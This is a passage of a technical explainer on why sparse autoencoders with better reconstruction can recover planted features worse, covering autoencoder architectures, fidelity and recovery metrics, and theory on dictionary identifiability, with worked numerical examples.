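# Why sparse autoencoders that reconstruct better can recover planted features worse

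## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and the two kinds of score

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that describes the state of the larger network at one layer while it processes one token (a word or piece of a word). The individual numbers, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing, such as closing brackets or the names of countries.

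Nobody has a list of the directions a language model uses, so researchers judge a sparse autoencoder mostly by fidelity, meaning how closely its reconstruction matches the original activation. With synthetic data, the experimenter plants the directions and can also score the autoencoder on whether it finds them. The two scores sometimes rank autoencoders in opposite orders.

### What the autoencoder computes

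Sparse autoencoders are based on a model of how networks store information. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) writes each activation x as a sum of unknown vectors g, called features, so that x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, where only a few of the coefficients a are nonzero. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network has more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works because few features are active at once, which keeps the interference between them small.

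The autoencoder tries to recover the g's and the a's from many examples of x. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

f = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Its decoder adds up directions, weighted by the surviving numbers:

x̂ = Df + b = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b and c are learned offsets. Entry i of f belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, and column dᵢ of the matrix D is that latent's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. A latent is active, or fires, when its entry in f is above zero. Much of the older literature uses "feature" both for the hidden unit and for the thing in the data it may have captured. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, call the hidden unit a "latent" and the thing in the data a "feature", a distinction that matters when a latent may not match a feature.

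Training minimises a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty on dense codes and λ sets its weight. The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has dimensions, so without some pressure towards sparsity the autoencoder could copy its input in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Many recipes add a small auxiliary term to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether.

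### Six ways to keep the code sparse

The oldest variant, L1, lets σ be the ReLU function (negative numbers become zero) and takes S to be the sum of the latents' values. Training then has to hold every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink f and stretch D to compensate, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes latents fire too weakly, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls shrinkage. For one latent whose direction exactly matches an input of magnitude 1, with λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½. The latent has the right direction and fires at the right time, yet a squared error of 0.25 remains, so part of an L1 autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't come from having the wrong directions. The paper's remedy,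 the gated autoencoder, uses one part of the encoder to decide which latents fire and another to estimate how strongly.

In a TopK autoencoder, the encoder keeps the k largest values on each input and zeroes the rest. This replaces the sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

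BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs but averages k, which can be a fraction. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that it activated one latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

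JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass unchanged and values below it become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with a latent whose reading is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets those small false readings through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them but also lowers every true reading, which a threshold would leave unchanged. Here the penalty S is the number of active latents. That count has no usable gradient, so training relies on an estimate of how the average loss changes with θ.

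Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested dolls, change the loss. The designer fixes or samples a series of prefix lengths, say the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and all 10,000, and adds up the reconstruction errors that each prefix achieves with its own latents only:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖²

where x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ uses the first m latents. The early latents have to do as well as they can without help, which favours general, common features there and leaves specialised ones to the later positions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, combine this loss with the BatchTopK rule in their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

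*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) brought matching pursuit to sparse autoencoders. This variant has no separate encoder matrix. It sets the residual r to the input x, finds the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto r, records that projection as the latent's value, subtracts the corresponding vector from r, and repeats for k steps. Each choice therefore depends on what the earlier choices left over, whereas the other five variants compute all latents from the input at once. The procedure may pick the same latent more than once, so at most k latents are active.

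### L0 and the measures of fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly through k. With L1 and JumpReLU, the researcher has to train with several values of λ and measure the L0 that each one gives.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so papers usually divide it by the total variance, which is the error of an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, also known as normalised mean squared error. One minus that fraction is the explained variance:

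explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − ‖E x‖²)

where E stands for the average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

For language models there is also a functional test. The researcher lets the model run, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, and measures how much worse the model then predicts the next token. The increase in prediction loss (cross-entropy) is the delta loss. Loss recovered puts the same quantity on a scale between two reference points:

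loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, and its loss with zeros in place of the activation is 12. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. Deleting a layer's whole state wrecks the model, which makes the denominator so large that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% by this formula, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

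These measures can rank the same autoencoders differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK had a lower normalised error than JumpReLU at every k they tried (16, 32 and 64), but did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16. Any claim of improved fidelity therefore needs to specify the measure.

### Reading a sparsity–fidelity plot

Reconstruction gets easier as more latents fire, so a fidelity score means little without its L0. Researchers therefore usually plot fidelity against L0, with each trained autoencoder as a point. They train one architecture at one dictionary size with a range of values for k or λ, then join the points into a curve. To compare two architectures, they check which curve has better fidelity at a given L0. If one curve is better at every L0, its architecture is a Pareto improvement on the other, meaning that it is more faithful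 at the same sparsity or sparser at the same fidelity.

Comparing reconstruction at the same L0 is fair only if the autoencoders are otherwise comparable. A larger dictionary, for example, reconstructs better at the same L0 because it has more directions to choose from. In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave the L1 baseline 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute their method could need in training.

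The practice dates from 2023 and 2024. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues plotted active latents against unexplained variance, but not to rank autoencoders. The curve fell smoothly, with no "knee", and they took this as some evidence, though not confirmation, that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations. By April 2024 the gated paper was using such curves to show that one architecture was better, reporting that gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as L1 ones for comparable fidelity. Gao and colleagues did the same for TopK in June. In July the JumpReLU paper compared three architectures with 131,000 latents each on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, and the BatchTopK paper followed in December.

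The ranking rests on the assumption that, at equal L0, better reconstruction means a better dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state this assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* and argue against it. The assumption is natural because, if activations are sparse sums of features, the true features should describe them with the fewest terms. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations more accurately with the same number of terms is then presumably closer to the true features.

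The researchers who made the plots relied on the assumption less than this suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a latent for every possible activation, but would tell us nothing. The JumpReLU paper calls the science of evaluating sparse autoencoders "still in its infancy". Its five human raters judged 405 latents in all and found those of JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders about equally interpretable, although the architectures differed on the plots. The sample was small, and interpretable latents need not be the right ones. Still, the plot was the only score that everybody reported and that changed with every new architecture. The 2025 Matryoshka paper instead proposed an architecture that gives up a little reconstruction quality at equal L0 for better results on other tests.

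### Data with planted features

The proxies used on language models are indirect, and some are noisy. According to the documentation of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic data, it is hard to tell from them whether a new architecture is better or just different. With synthetic data, researchers build x from a known list of features, so they can check directly whether those features are recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the fullest version of this method in *SynthSAEBench*, and most smaller experiments are special cases of it.

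The experimenter first draws each direction gⱼ as a random vector scaled to length one. Random directions in D dimensions overlap slightly, with a typical cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones) on the order of 1/√D. An optional optimisation step reduces the overlaps further. In a small experiment with more dimensions than features, the experimenter can make the directions exactly perpendicular, which leaves out superposition.

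Each planted feature j is active on a given input with probability pⱼ. These probabilities sum to the true L0, the average number of planted features active per input. For example, five features with p = 0.4 each give a true L0 of 2. When a feature is active, its magnitude is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and spread specific to that feature, and negative draws are set to zero. The input x is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its magnitude, sometimes plus a constant offset.

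Two optional steps make the data more like language. The first makes features fire in a correlated way instead of independently. The experimenter draws a standard normal number for each feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers, and feature j fires when its number exceeds a threshold set so that this happens with probability pⱼ. Each feature keeps its own firing rate, and only how often features fire together changes. Two features with p = 0.4 fire together on 16% of inputs if they are independent, and on about 24% if their underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.5.

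The second is hierarchy. The experimenter arranges features in trees and sets a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is inactive, just as "comma" cannot be present without "punctuation mark". Siblings may also be made mutually exclusive. Setting magnitudes to zero lowers each child's firing rate, which the experimenter can correct by raising the child's initial probability in proportion. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used a small tree in 20 dimensions, sampling each feature only when its parent was present.

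Because the features are known, the experimenter can also build a ground-truth autoencoder by hand, with exactly one latent per planted feature. Its decoder columns are the planted directions, its encoder is the transpose of that matrix, and its offsets are zero. If the directions are perpendicular, the encoder recovers each feature's magnitude exactly. If they overlap, the features interfere. For example, when two features have a cosine of 0.2 and only the first is active, at magnitude 1, the encoder gives the second feature's latent a value of 0.2, which σ has to suppress. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this autoencoder for comparison in *Sparse but Wrong*, holding its directions fixed and varying only how many latents may fire.

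### Scoring recovery, with three latents

Recovery depends on whether a latent points in the right direction and whether it fires on the right inputs. A small example is enough to compute every score. Three planted features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 has latents A, B and C with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its encoder uses the same directions, without bias terms. All magnitudes are 1, and there are ten inputs.

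| Inputs | Planted features active | x | Latent kept, and its value | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | A, 1.0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | B, 1.4 | (1.12, 0.84, 0) | 0.04 |
| 5–6 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | B, 0.6 | (0.48, 0.36, 0) | 0.64 |
| 7–10 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | C, 1.0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

L0 is 1 and the true L0 is 1.1. The mean squared error is 1.32/10 = 0.132, the total variance of the inputs is 0.69, and the explained variance is 0.81.

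The first recovery score is the absolute cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest planted feature, averaged over the latents. A and C score 1. B scores 0.8 with feature 1, which A already matches. The average is 0.93, even though no latent has feature 2 as its nearest feature.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by pairing each feature with at most one latent. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and MCC is the average similarity over the pairs. Here A is paired with feature 1 and C with feature 3, which leaves B with feature 2, at a similarity of 0.6. MCC is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.87. A related score, uniqueness, is the number of different features that are nearest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents, which is 2/3 in this case. The number of pairs in MCC equals the size of the smaller set, so an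 autoencoder with far fewer latents than there are features is not penalized for the features it leaves out.

The timing scores treat each latent as a detector for its nearest feature. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present. Recall (R) is the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

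| Latent | Nearest feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | 3 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Latent B fires on inputs 4, 5 and 6, exactly the inputs where feature 2 is present, so as a detector for feature 2 it would have an F1 of 1. It scores 0.29 because latents are paired with features by direction, and B points mostly towards feature 1. A low F1 can come from a latent that fires on the right inputs for one feature but points mostly towards another, which is a reason to read F1 and MCC together.

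The ground-truth autoencoder, also held to k = 1, reconstructs nine of the ten inputs perfectly. On input 4, its latents for features 1 and 2 tie. If it keeps the latent for feature 1, it misses feature 2 and has a squared error of 1, whereas latent B covers both features and has an error of 0.04. The ground-truth autoencoder still beats A, B and C on both kinds of score, with an explained variance of 0.86, an MCC of 1 and a mean F1 of 0.93. But one more input like input 4 would put A, B and C ahead on explained variance, 0.83 to 0.74, with their MCC still at 0.87.

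## When better reconstruction should mean better recovery

Under certain conditions, choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error is a sound way to find the planted features. The argument has five premises:

1. The L0 budget covers all the features active on an input.
2. The autoencoder has at least as many latents as the data has features.
3. The encoder can find the right code, so that the right latents fire with the right values.
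4. No other dictionary describes the data as well with the same number of active latents or fewer.
5. Training reaches the optimum of its objective.

### The argument on perpendicular features

When the planted directions are perpendicular, the ground-truth encoder outputs the exact magnitude of each active feature and 0 for every absent one. If k is at least the number of active features, TopK keeps every nonzero output and the decoder reconstructs every input x exactly, so the error is zero, the lowest possible for any autoencoder.

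The argument so far uses premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 means only the planted dictionary achieves zero error at this L0, and premise 5 means training ends at that dictionary. The trained latents then match the features, apart from their order and scale.

This applies only to a perfect score. Sparsity–fidelity plots compare imperfect autoencoders, so using them to judge recovery also requires assuming that reconstruction error falls steadily as a dictionary gets closer to the planted one.

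Each premise can fail in its own way:

| Premise that fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| The budget covers the active features | The ground-truth autoencoder has to drop some features, and latents that mix correlated features lose less |
| There are enough latents | A latent that blends correlated features covers more of the data than a latent for one of them (hedging) |
| The encoder can find the right code | Overlapping features disturb each other's readings, so the wrong latents fire or the values are off |
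| No other dictionary does as well | Where one feature fires only with another, or two often fire together, a latent for the combination saves an active latent (absorption and composite latents) |
| Training reaches the optimum | Training stops at a dictionary with a higher loss than the planted one |

### Poor recovery, reversed rankings and a losing ground truth

Three findings often pass for the same one, although they support different conclusions.

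An autoencoder can have high fidelity and poor recovery. For example, four planted features might lie in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and be active one at a time. Suppose a ReLU autoencoder has four latents whose directions are the planted ones rotated by 45°, with no limit on how many may fire. On the input (1, 0), two latents fire at 0.71 each, and their contributions sum to exactly (1, 0). The same happens for every input, so the explained variance is 1, but the MCC is 0.71. The planted dictionary also has zero error and uses one active latent per input instead of two, so a sparsity–fidelity plot would favour it. The example therefore doesn't show that rankings by fidelity are misleading.

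Reconstruction error can favor the autoencoder with worse recovery only when both autoencoders are trained, not when one is the ground truth. Suppose the data has a single feature of magnitude 1. The L1 latent from the earlier shrinkage example has exactly the right direction but fires at half strength, so its squared error is 0.25. A TopK latent whose training stopped early points 20° away from the feature. It reconstructs the input's projection onto its own direction, with a squared error of sin² 20° = 0.12. Both have an L0 of 1. Choosing the lower error would therefore select the TopK latent, even though its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.94, against 1 for the L1 latent. The ground-truth autoencoder has zero error, lower than either.

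In the remaining case, a trained autoencoder reconstructs better than the ground-truth one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11, and held both autoencoders to an L0 of 5. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the ground-truth one 4.88. They conclude that the usual plots would lead researchers to reject a training method that found the true features. That follows, at least at this L0. But the comparison includes only one trained autoencoder. Among several imperfect ones, those that reconstruct better could still be closer to the planted features, so we would need separate evidence that better reconstruction goes with worse recovery among trained autoencoders.

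### A wrong optimum or a missed one

When a trained autoencoder differs from the planted one, either the planted one is not the objective's optimum, or it is and training failed to reach it. Better optimisation fixes only the second problem. If the objective is wrong, optimising it better can move the autoencoder further from the planted features.

One way to test whether the objective causes poor recovery is to start training at the planted solution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with five features, a true L0 of 2 and an autoencoder L0 of 1.8. Training moved the latents away from the features they started on, so the objective at that L0 was the cause.

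They also produced the opposite case with the 50-feature data. They raised the L0 gradually from 2 to the correct 11 over 25,000 training steps and held it there for another 5,000, but many latents were still wrong at the end. When they instead lowered the L0 from 20 to 11, the autoencoder found the features. Both runs ended with the same objective, so the difference came from how the L0 changed during training. The last phase was short, and longer training might have corrected some of the latents.

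With synthetic data, one can also check directly by computing the training loss of the ground-truth autoencoder. If that loss is lower than the loss training reached, training missed a better solution. If it is higher, the ground-truth autoencoder is not the optimum, as with the errors of 4.88 and 2.73 above.

### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematicians studied premises 3 and 4 long before sparse autoencoders. The simplest version assumes that the dictionary is known and asks whether an input could have two different sparse codes in it. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that a code is the only one that sparse if its number of active elements k satisfies

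k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

At μ = 0.15 the right side is 3.83, so the guarantee covers at most three active features.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) set out the proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. If two different codes, each with k active elements, give the same input, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and adds up to the zero vector. So some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, meaning one of them is a combination of the others. But p unit-length directions can't be dependent if (p − 1)μ < 1, because each overlaps too little with the others combined. So two such codes can exist only if 2k ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

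The bound is conservative because it assumes every pair of directions is as bad as the worst pair. A sharper version uses the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. It guarantees that a code is unique if the number of active features is less than half the spark. Random directions in n dimensions have a spark of n + 1, so in 100 dimensions codes with up to 50 active features are unique. However, the spark is very hard to compute for a given dictionary, and a unique code may still be hard to find.

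Under the μ bound, two standard search methods do find it, as Bruckstein and colleagues show. One minimises the sum of the absolute values in the code. The other is a version of matching pursuit that refits all its values after each choice. Most sparse autoencoders do much less, with a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off. Suppose k features are active, with magnitudes between m and M, and the encoder uses the planted directions. An active feature's reading is at least m − (k − 1)μM, and an inactive one's is at most kμM. The right latents are certain to have the k largest readings if

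k < ½(1 + (m/M)/μ)

With equal magnitudes, this is the same bound as before. If the strongest active feature is three times as strong as the weakest, the right side falls to 1.6 at μ = 0.15, so the guarantee no longer covers even two active features.

Overlap also distorts the activation values. If two features with an overlap of 0.15 are both active at magnitude 1, the ground-truth autoencoder gives each a value of 1.15 and has a squared error of 0.05, even though it chooses the right latents. A trained encoder can compensate for some of this error.

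Real activations are probably not exact sums of a few features, and the remainder acts as noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse codes are in general unstable under noise. They show that recovery is stable only for sufficiently sparse codes in dictionaries with a favourable structure.

### When the dictionary itself is identifiable

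An autoencoder has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, and unique codes don't guarantee a unique dictionary. For example, suppose two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), always fire together with varying magnitudes. Since μ = 0, every input has exactly one code in the planted dictionary. But latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) also reconstruct every input exactly with two positive values, as do infinitely many other pairs. Because neither feature ever fires alone or with a different feature, the data can't be used to tell which pair was planted.

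Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that exact sparse reconstruction guarantees recovery under two conditions. No two codes with at most k active features may produce the same input, and every set of k features must occur together often enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most k active elements per input, then matches the planted one up to order and scale.

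The case k = 2 shows the idea of the proof. Inputs made from features 1 and 2 fill a plane. If there are enough of these inputs, many must use the same two latents of a rival dictionary, so those latents span the same plane. The same is true for every other pair of features. The rival dictionary has only as many latents as there are features, so planes have to share latents, and a shared latent must lie on the line where its planes meet. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1.

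Both the equal size and the full set of combinations matter. Five features form ten pairs, so a dictionary of 20 latents could give each pair two latents of its own, reconstruct everything at an L0 of 2, and contain none of the planted directions. Premise 2 allows spare latents, but they make more rival dictionaries possible, which premise 4 then has to exclude. If "comma" never occurs without "punctuation mark", some combinations are missing however much data there is.

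With randomly drawn magnitudes, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough to satisfy the theorem, or about 450 billion examples for 50 features and k = 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered their 50 features at the correct L0 from 15 million samples, so recovery is possible with far fewer examples than that.

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) study training that minimises the sum of the absolute values in the codes, subject to exact reconstruction. They ask separately whether the planted dictionary is a local minimum, so that training that starts nearby stays there, and whether it is the only local minimum, so that training reaches it from any starting point.

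They answer the first for as many features as dimensions. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and its coefficient is drawn from a normal distribution. For each direction, take the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps with all the others, and call the largest result μ₂. With enough data, the planted dictionary is a local minimum if

μ₂ < 1 − p

Ten directions that all overlap by 0.1 have μ₂ = 0.3, so the condition holds as long as each feature is active less than 70% of the time. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In simulations with two features, the planted dictionary was usually the only local minimum, but Gribonval and Schnass don't prove this.

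Their result does not cover superposition or noise, and it assumes that features fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite later work by Wu and Yu (2018), which covers the case of more features than dimensions when the number of active features is on the order of 1/μ².

### Sparse autoencoders that need extremely sparse features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an autoencoder's latents exactly match the values of the planted features, which is a stricter requirement than recovering their directions. In their model, each feature is absent with probability S, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, and there are no offsets. They minimise reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. They argue that the planted directions are an optimal solution, but that the latents' values are generally wrong unless S approaches 1.

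In one of their examples the planted directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with magnitudes 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2). The encoder gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, from which the decoder reconstructs the input perfectly. But the strongest feature is recovered at 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the third at 0 instead of 0.8.

The paper has a formula for this gap. If e is the difference between the true and recovered values and G is the matrix of planted directions, then for an autoencoder with those directions

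reconstruction error = ‖e‖² + eᵀ(GᵀG − I)e

In the example, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖e‖² is 1.28. The second term, which comes from the overlaps, is −1.28, so the reconstruction error is zero. As S approaches 1, inputs almost never have more than one active feature. For inputs with at most one active feature, every value is exact if no two directions have a positive overlap.

The examples are correct, but the general theorems are weaker than they look. The proof that the planted directions are optimal shows only that the reconstruction error averages to zero in each dimension, which doesn't prove that they are a minimum. For three features at 120° to each other in a plane, four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every input exactly, while the planted directions leave an error whenever two features are active at different strengths. The paper also claims that the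 planted solution is unique when S approaches 1 and there are as many latents as features. If the planted features are the four directions above, four latents turned by 45° from them are a counterexample. Allowing only one active latent would rule out this counterexample, so the claim needs a constraint on sparsity.

The synthetic tests went beyond the conditions of the theorems. They used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 directions can avoid positive overlaps, and autoencoders with 200 latents. As the features became sparser, fewer planted features activated each latent on average, as the theory predicted.

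As a remedy, Cui and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error in each input dimension by a weight that is smaller where many features overlap. Since the overlaps are unknown in practice, they base the weight on the dimension's variance. When features were not very sparse, the weighted autoencoder's latent values were closer to the planted ones than the standard autoencoder's, although the two had about the same reconstruction error.

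Why the weights help is less clear. In the example with the input (0.5, 0.2), the reconstruction error is zero under any weights, so the wrong code remains optimal. The weights may help by changing which solution training reaches. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the weighting raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. That score measures how well another model can predict a latent's firing from a written description, not how well the autoencoder recovers features.

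## Fewer active latents than active features

An autoencoder limited to five latents on an input with eleven active features cannot use a separate latent for each feature. Under this limit, the ground-truth autoencoder, whose latents are the planted directions, uses the five strongest on each input and ignores the other six, but other dictionaries reach a lower error. A latent that points partly towards a second feature captures some of both when they occur together and adds little error when they don't, so training on reconstruction error moves latents off the planted directions.

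### Two features and one active latent

Theorem F.1 of *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) covers the smallest case, which has two perpendicular features, g₁ and g₂, and an autoencoder that has two latents but may use only one per input. The autoencoder has no offsets and is tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same directions. If a latent with direction d fires on input x, the reconstruction is the projection of x onto d, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (d·x)².

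Suppose every active feature has magnitude 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, feature 2 alone on another 30%, both together on 30%, and neither on the remaining 10%. The true L0 is 1.2. The correct dictionary perfectly reconstructs inputs with one active feature but misses one of the two features on every joint input, giving an error of 1 on those inputs, so its average error is 0.30.

Now tilt latent 1 towards feature 2 and leave latent 2 where it is. Let latent 1 point along wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂, rescaled to length one, so that w = 1 is the correct direction. As long as w is at least ½, the encoder picks latent 1 both when feature 1 is alone and when both features are present. The errors on those inputs are

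feature 1 alone: (1 − w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

both features: (1 − 2w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Mixing weight w | Cosine of latent 1 with feature 1 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.238 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.176 |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.115 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

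At w = 0.9, the latent is only 6° off, but the error has already fallen by a fifth. The error is lowest, at 0.115, when w is about 0.62 and the latent is 32° off. This dictionary has a mean correlation coefficient of 0.93, compared with 1 for the correct dictionary.

With θ for the angle of the tilt, P₁ for the probability of feature 1 alone and P₁₂ for the probability of both, the average error is

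P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest where tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁. The right side is above zero whenever the two features ever occur together, so the best latent 1 always has some tilt. In this example no other pair of directions does better than 0.115. Each latent serves a group of inputs, there are only a few ways to divide three kinds of input between two latents, and every division that doesn't put the joint inputs with one of the single features costs at least 0.30. Separate encoder weights wouldn't help either, since the projection is already the best value a latent can take.

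In the paper's numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The error is 0.154 at w = 0.6, compared with 0.40 for the correct dictionary. But a feature that never occurs alone is a child of the other, and latents along g₁ and g₁ + g₂ would reconstruct every input exactly. The tilt still lowers the error when feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and both together each occur on 30% of inputs.

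In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had already found the same trade-off in autoencoders with too few latents. They gave a tied autoencoder one latent for two features, where feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, and computed the loss for every mixture of the two. The minimum lay between the features both when feature 1 occurred mostly alone (30% alone, 10% with feature 2) and when it occurred mostly with feature 2 (10% alone, 30% with feature 2). The formula above puts the best angle at 17° in the first case and 40° in the second. In these experiments, a feature lacks its own latent because the dictionary is too small. When L0 is too low, the latent exists but the encoder can't always switch it on, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard as another form of hedging.

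### The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum

Theorem F.2 extends the example of two features and one slot to any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each and a limit of k active latents per input. It shows that a small move away from the correct dictionary lowers the error, so gradient training would leave the correct dictionary even if it started there. The theorem doesn't identify the best dictionary.

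The proof picks two features i and j for which the following sometimes happens: latent i fires, feature j is present, and latent j misses the cut. If any input has more than k active features, such a pair exists, because some active feature gets a latent and another doesn't. Then it tilts latent i slightly, to (gᵢ + εgⱼ)/√(1 + ε²), and leaves all other latents in place. Only the error in the plane of gᵢ and gⱼ changes, and it depends on which latents fire. With aᵢ and aⱼ for the magnitudes of the two features:

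| Inputs | Squared error in the plane | Slope at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent i fires; feature j is present but latent j does not fire | (aⱼ − εaᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) | −2aᵢaⱼ |
| Both latents fire | ε²(aᵢ² + aⱼ²) / (1 + ε²) | 0 |
| Latent i fires; feature j is absent | ε²aᵢ² / (1 + ε²) | 0 |
| Latent i does not fire | does not depend on ε | 0 |

If q is the probability of the inputs in the top row, the slope of the average error is −2q times the average of aᵢaⱼ on those inputs. Both magnitudes are positive there, so the slope is negative and a small positive ε lowers the error.

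The tilt lowers the error by an amount proportional to ε, while the error it adds grows with ε². With ε = 0.01 and magnitudes of 1, it lowers the error by about 0.02 on inputs in the top row and raises it by at most 0.0002 on all others. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if more than about one input in a hundred belongs to the top row. If such inputs are rarer, a smaller tilt lowers it. The proof also requires magnitudes that vary continuously, so that ties almost never happen and a tiny tilt doesn't change which latents the encoder keeps.

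If magnitudes are near 1 and the same latents fire as before, the best shift ε of latent i towards feature j is roughly q/(2r + s), where r is the probability that both latents fire and s is the probability that latent i fires without feature j. If q is 1%, r is 5% and s is 20%, then ε is about 0.03, a tilt of 2°. This is negligible for a single pair, but when k is well below the true L0, the condition holds for nearly every pair, so each latent is pushed towards many features.

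### Five features and fifty

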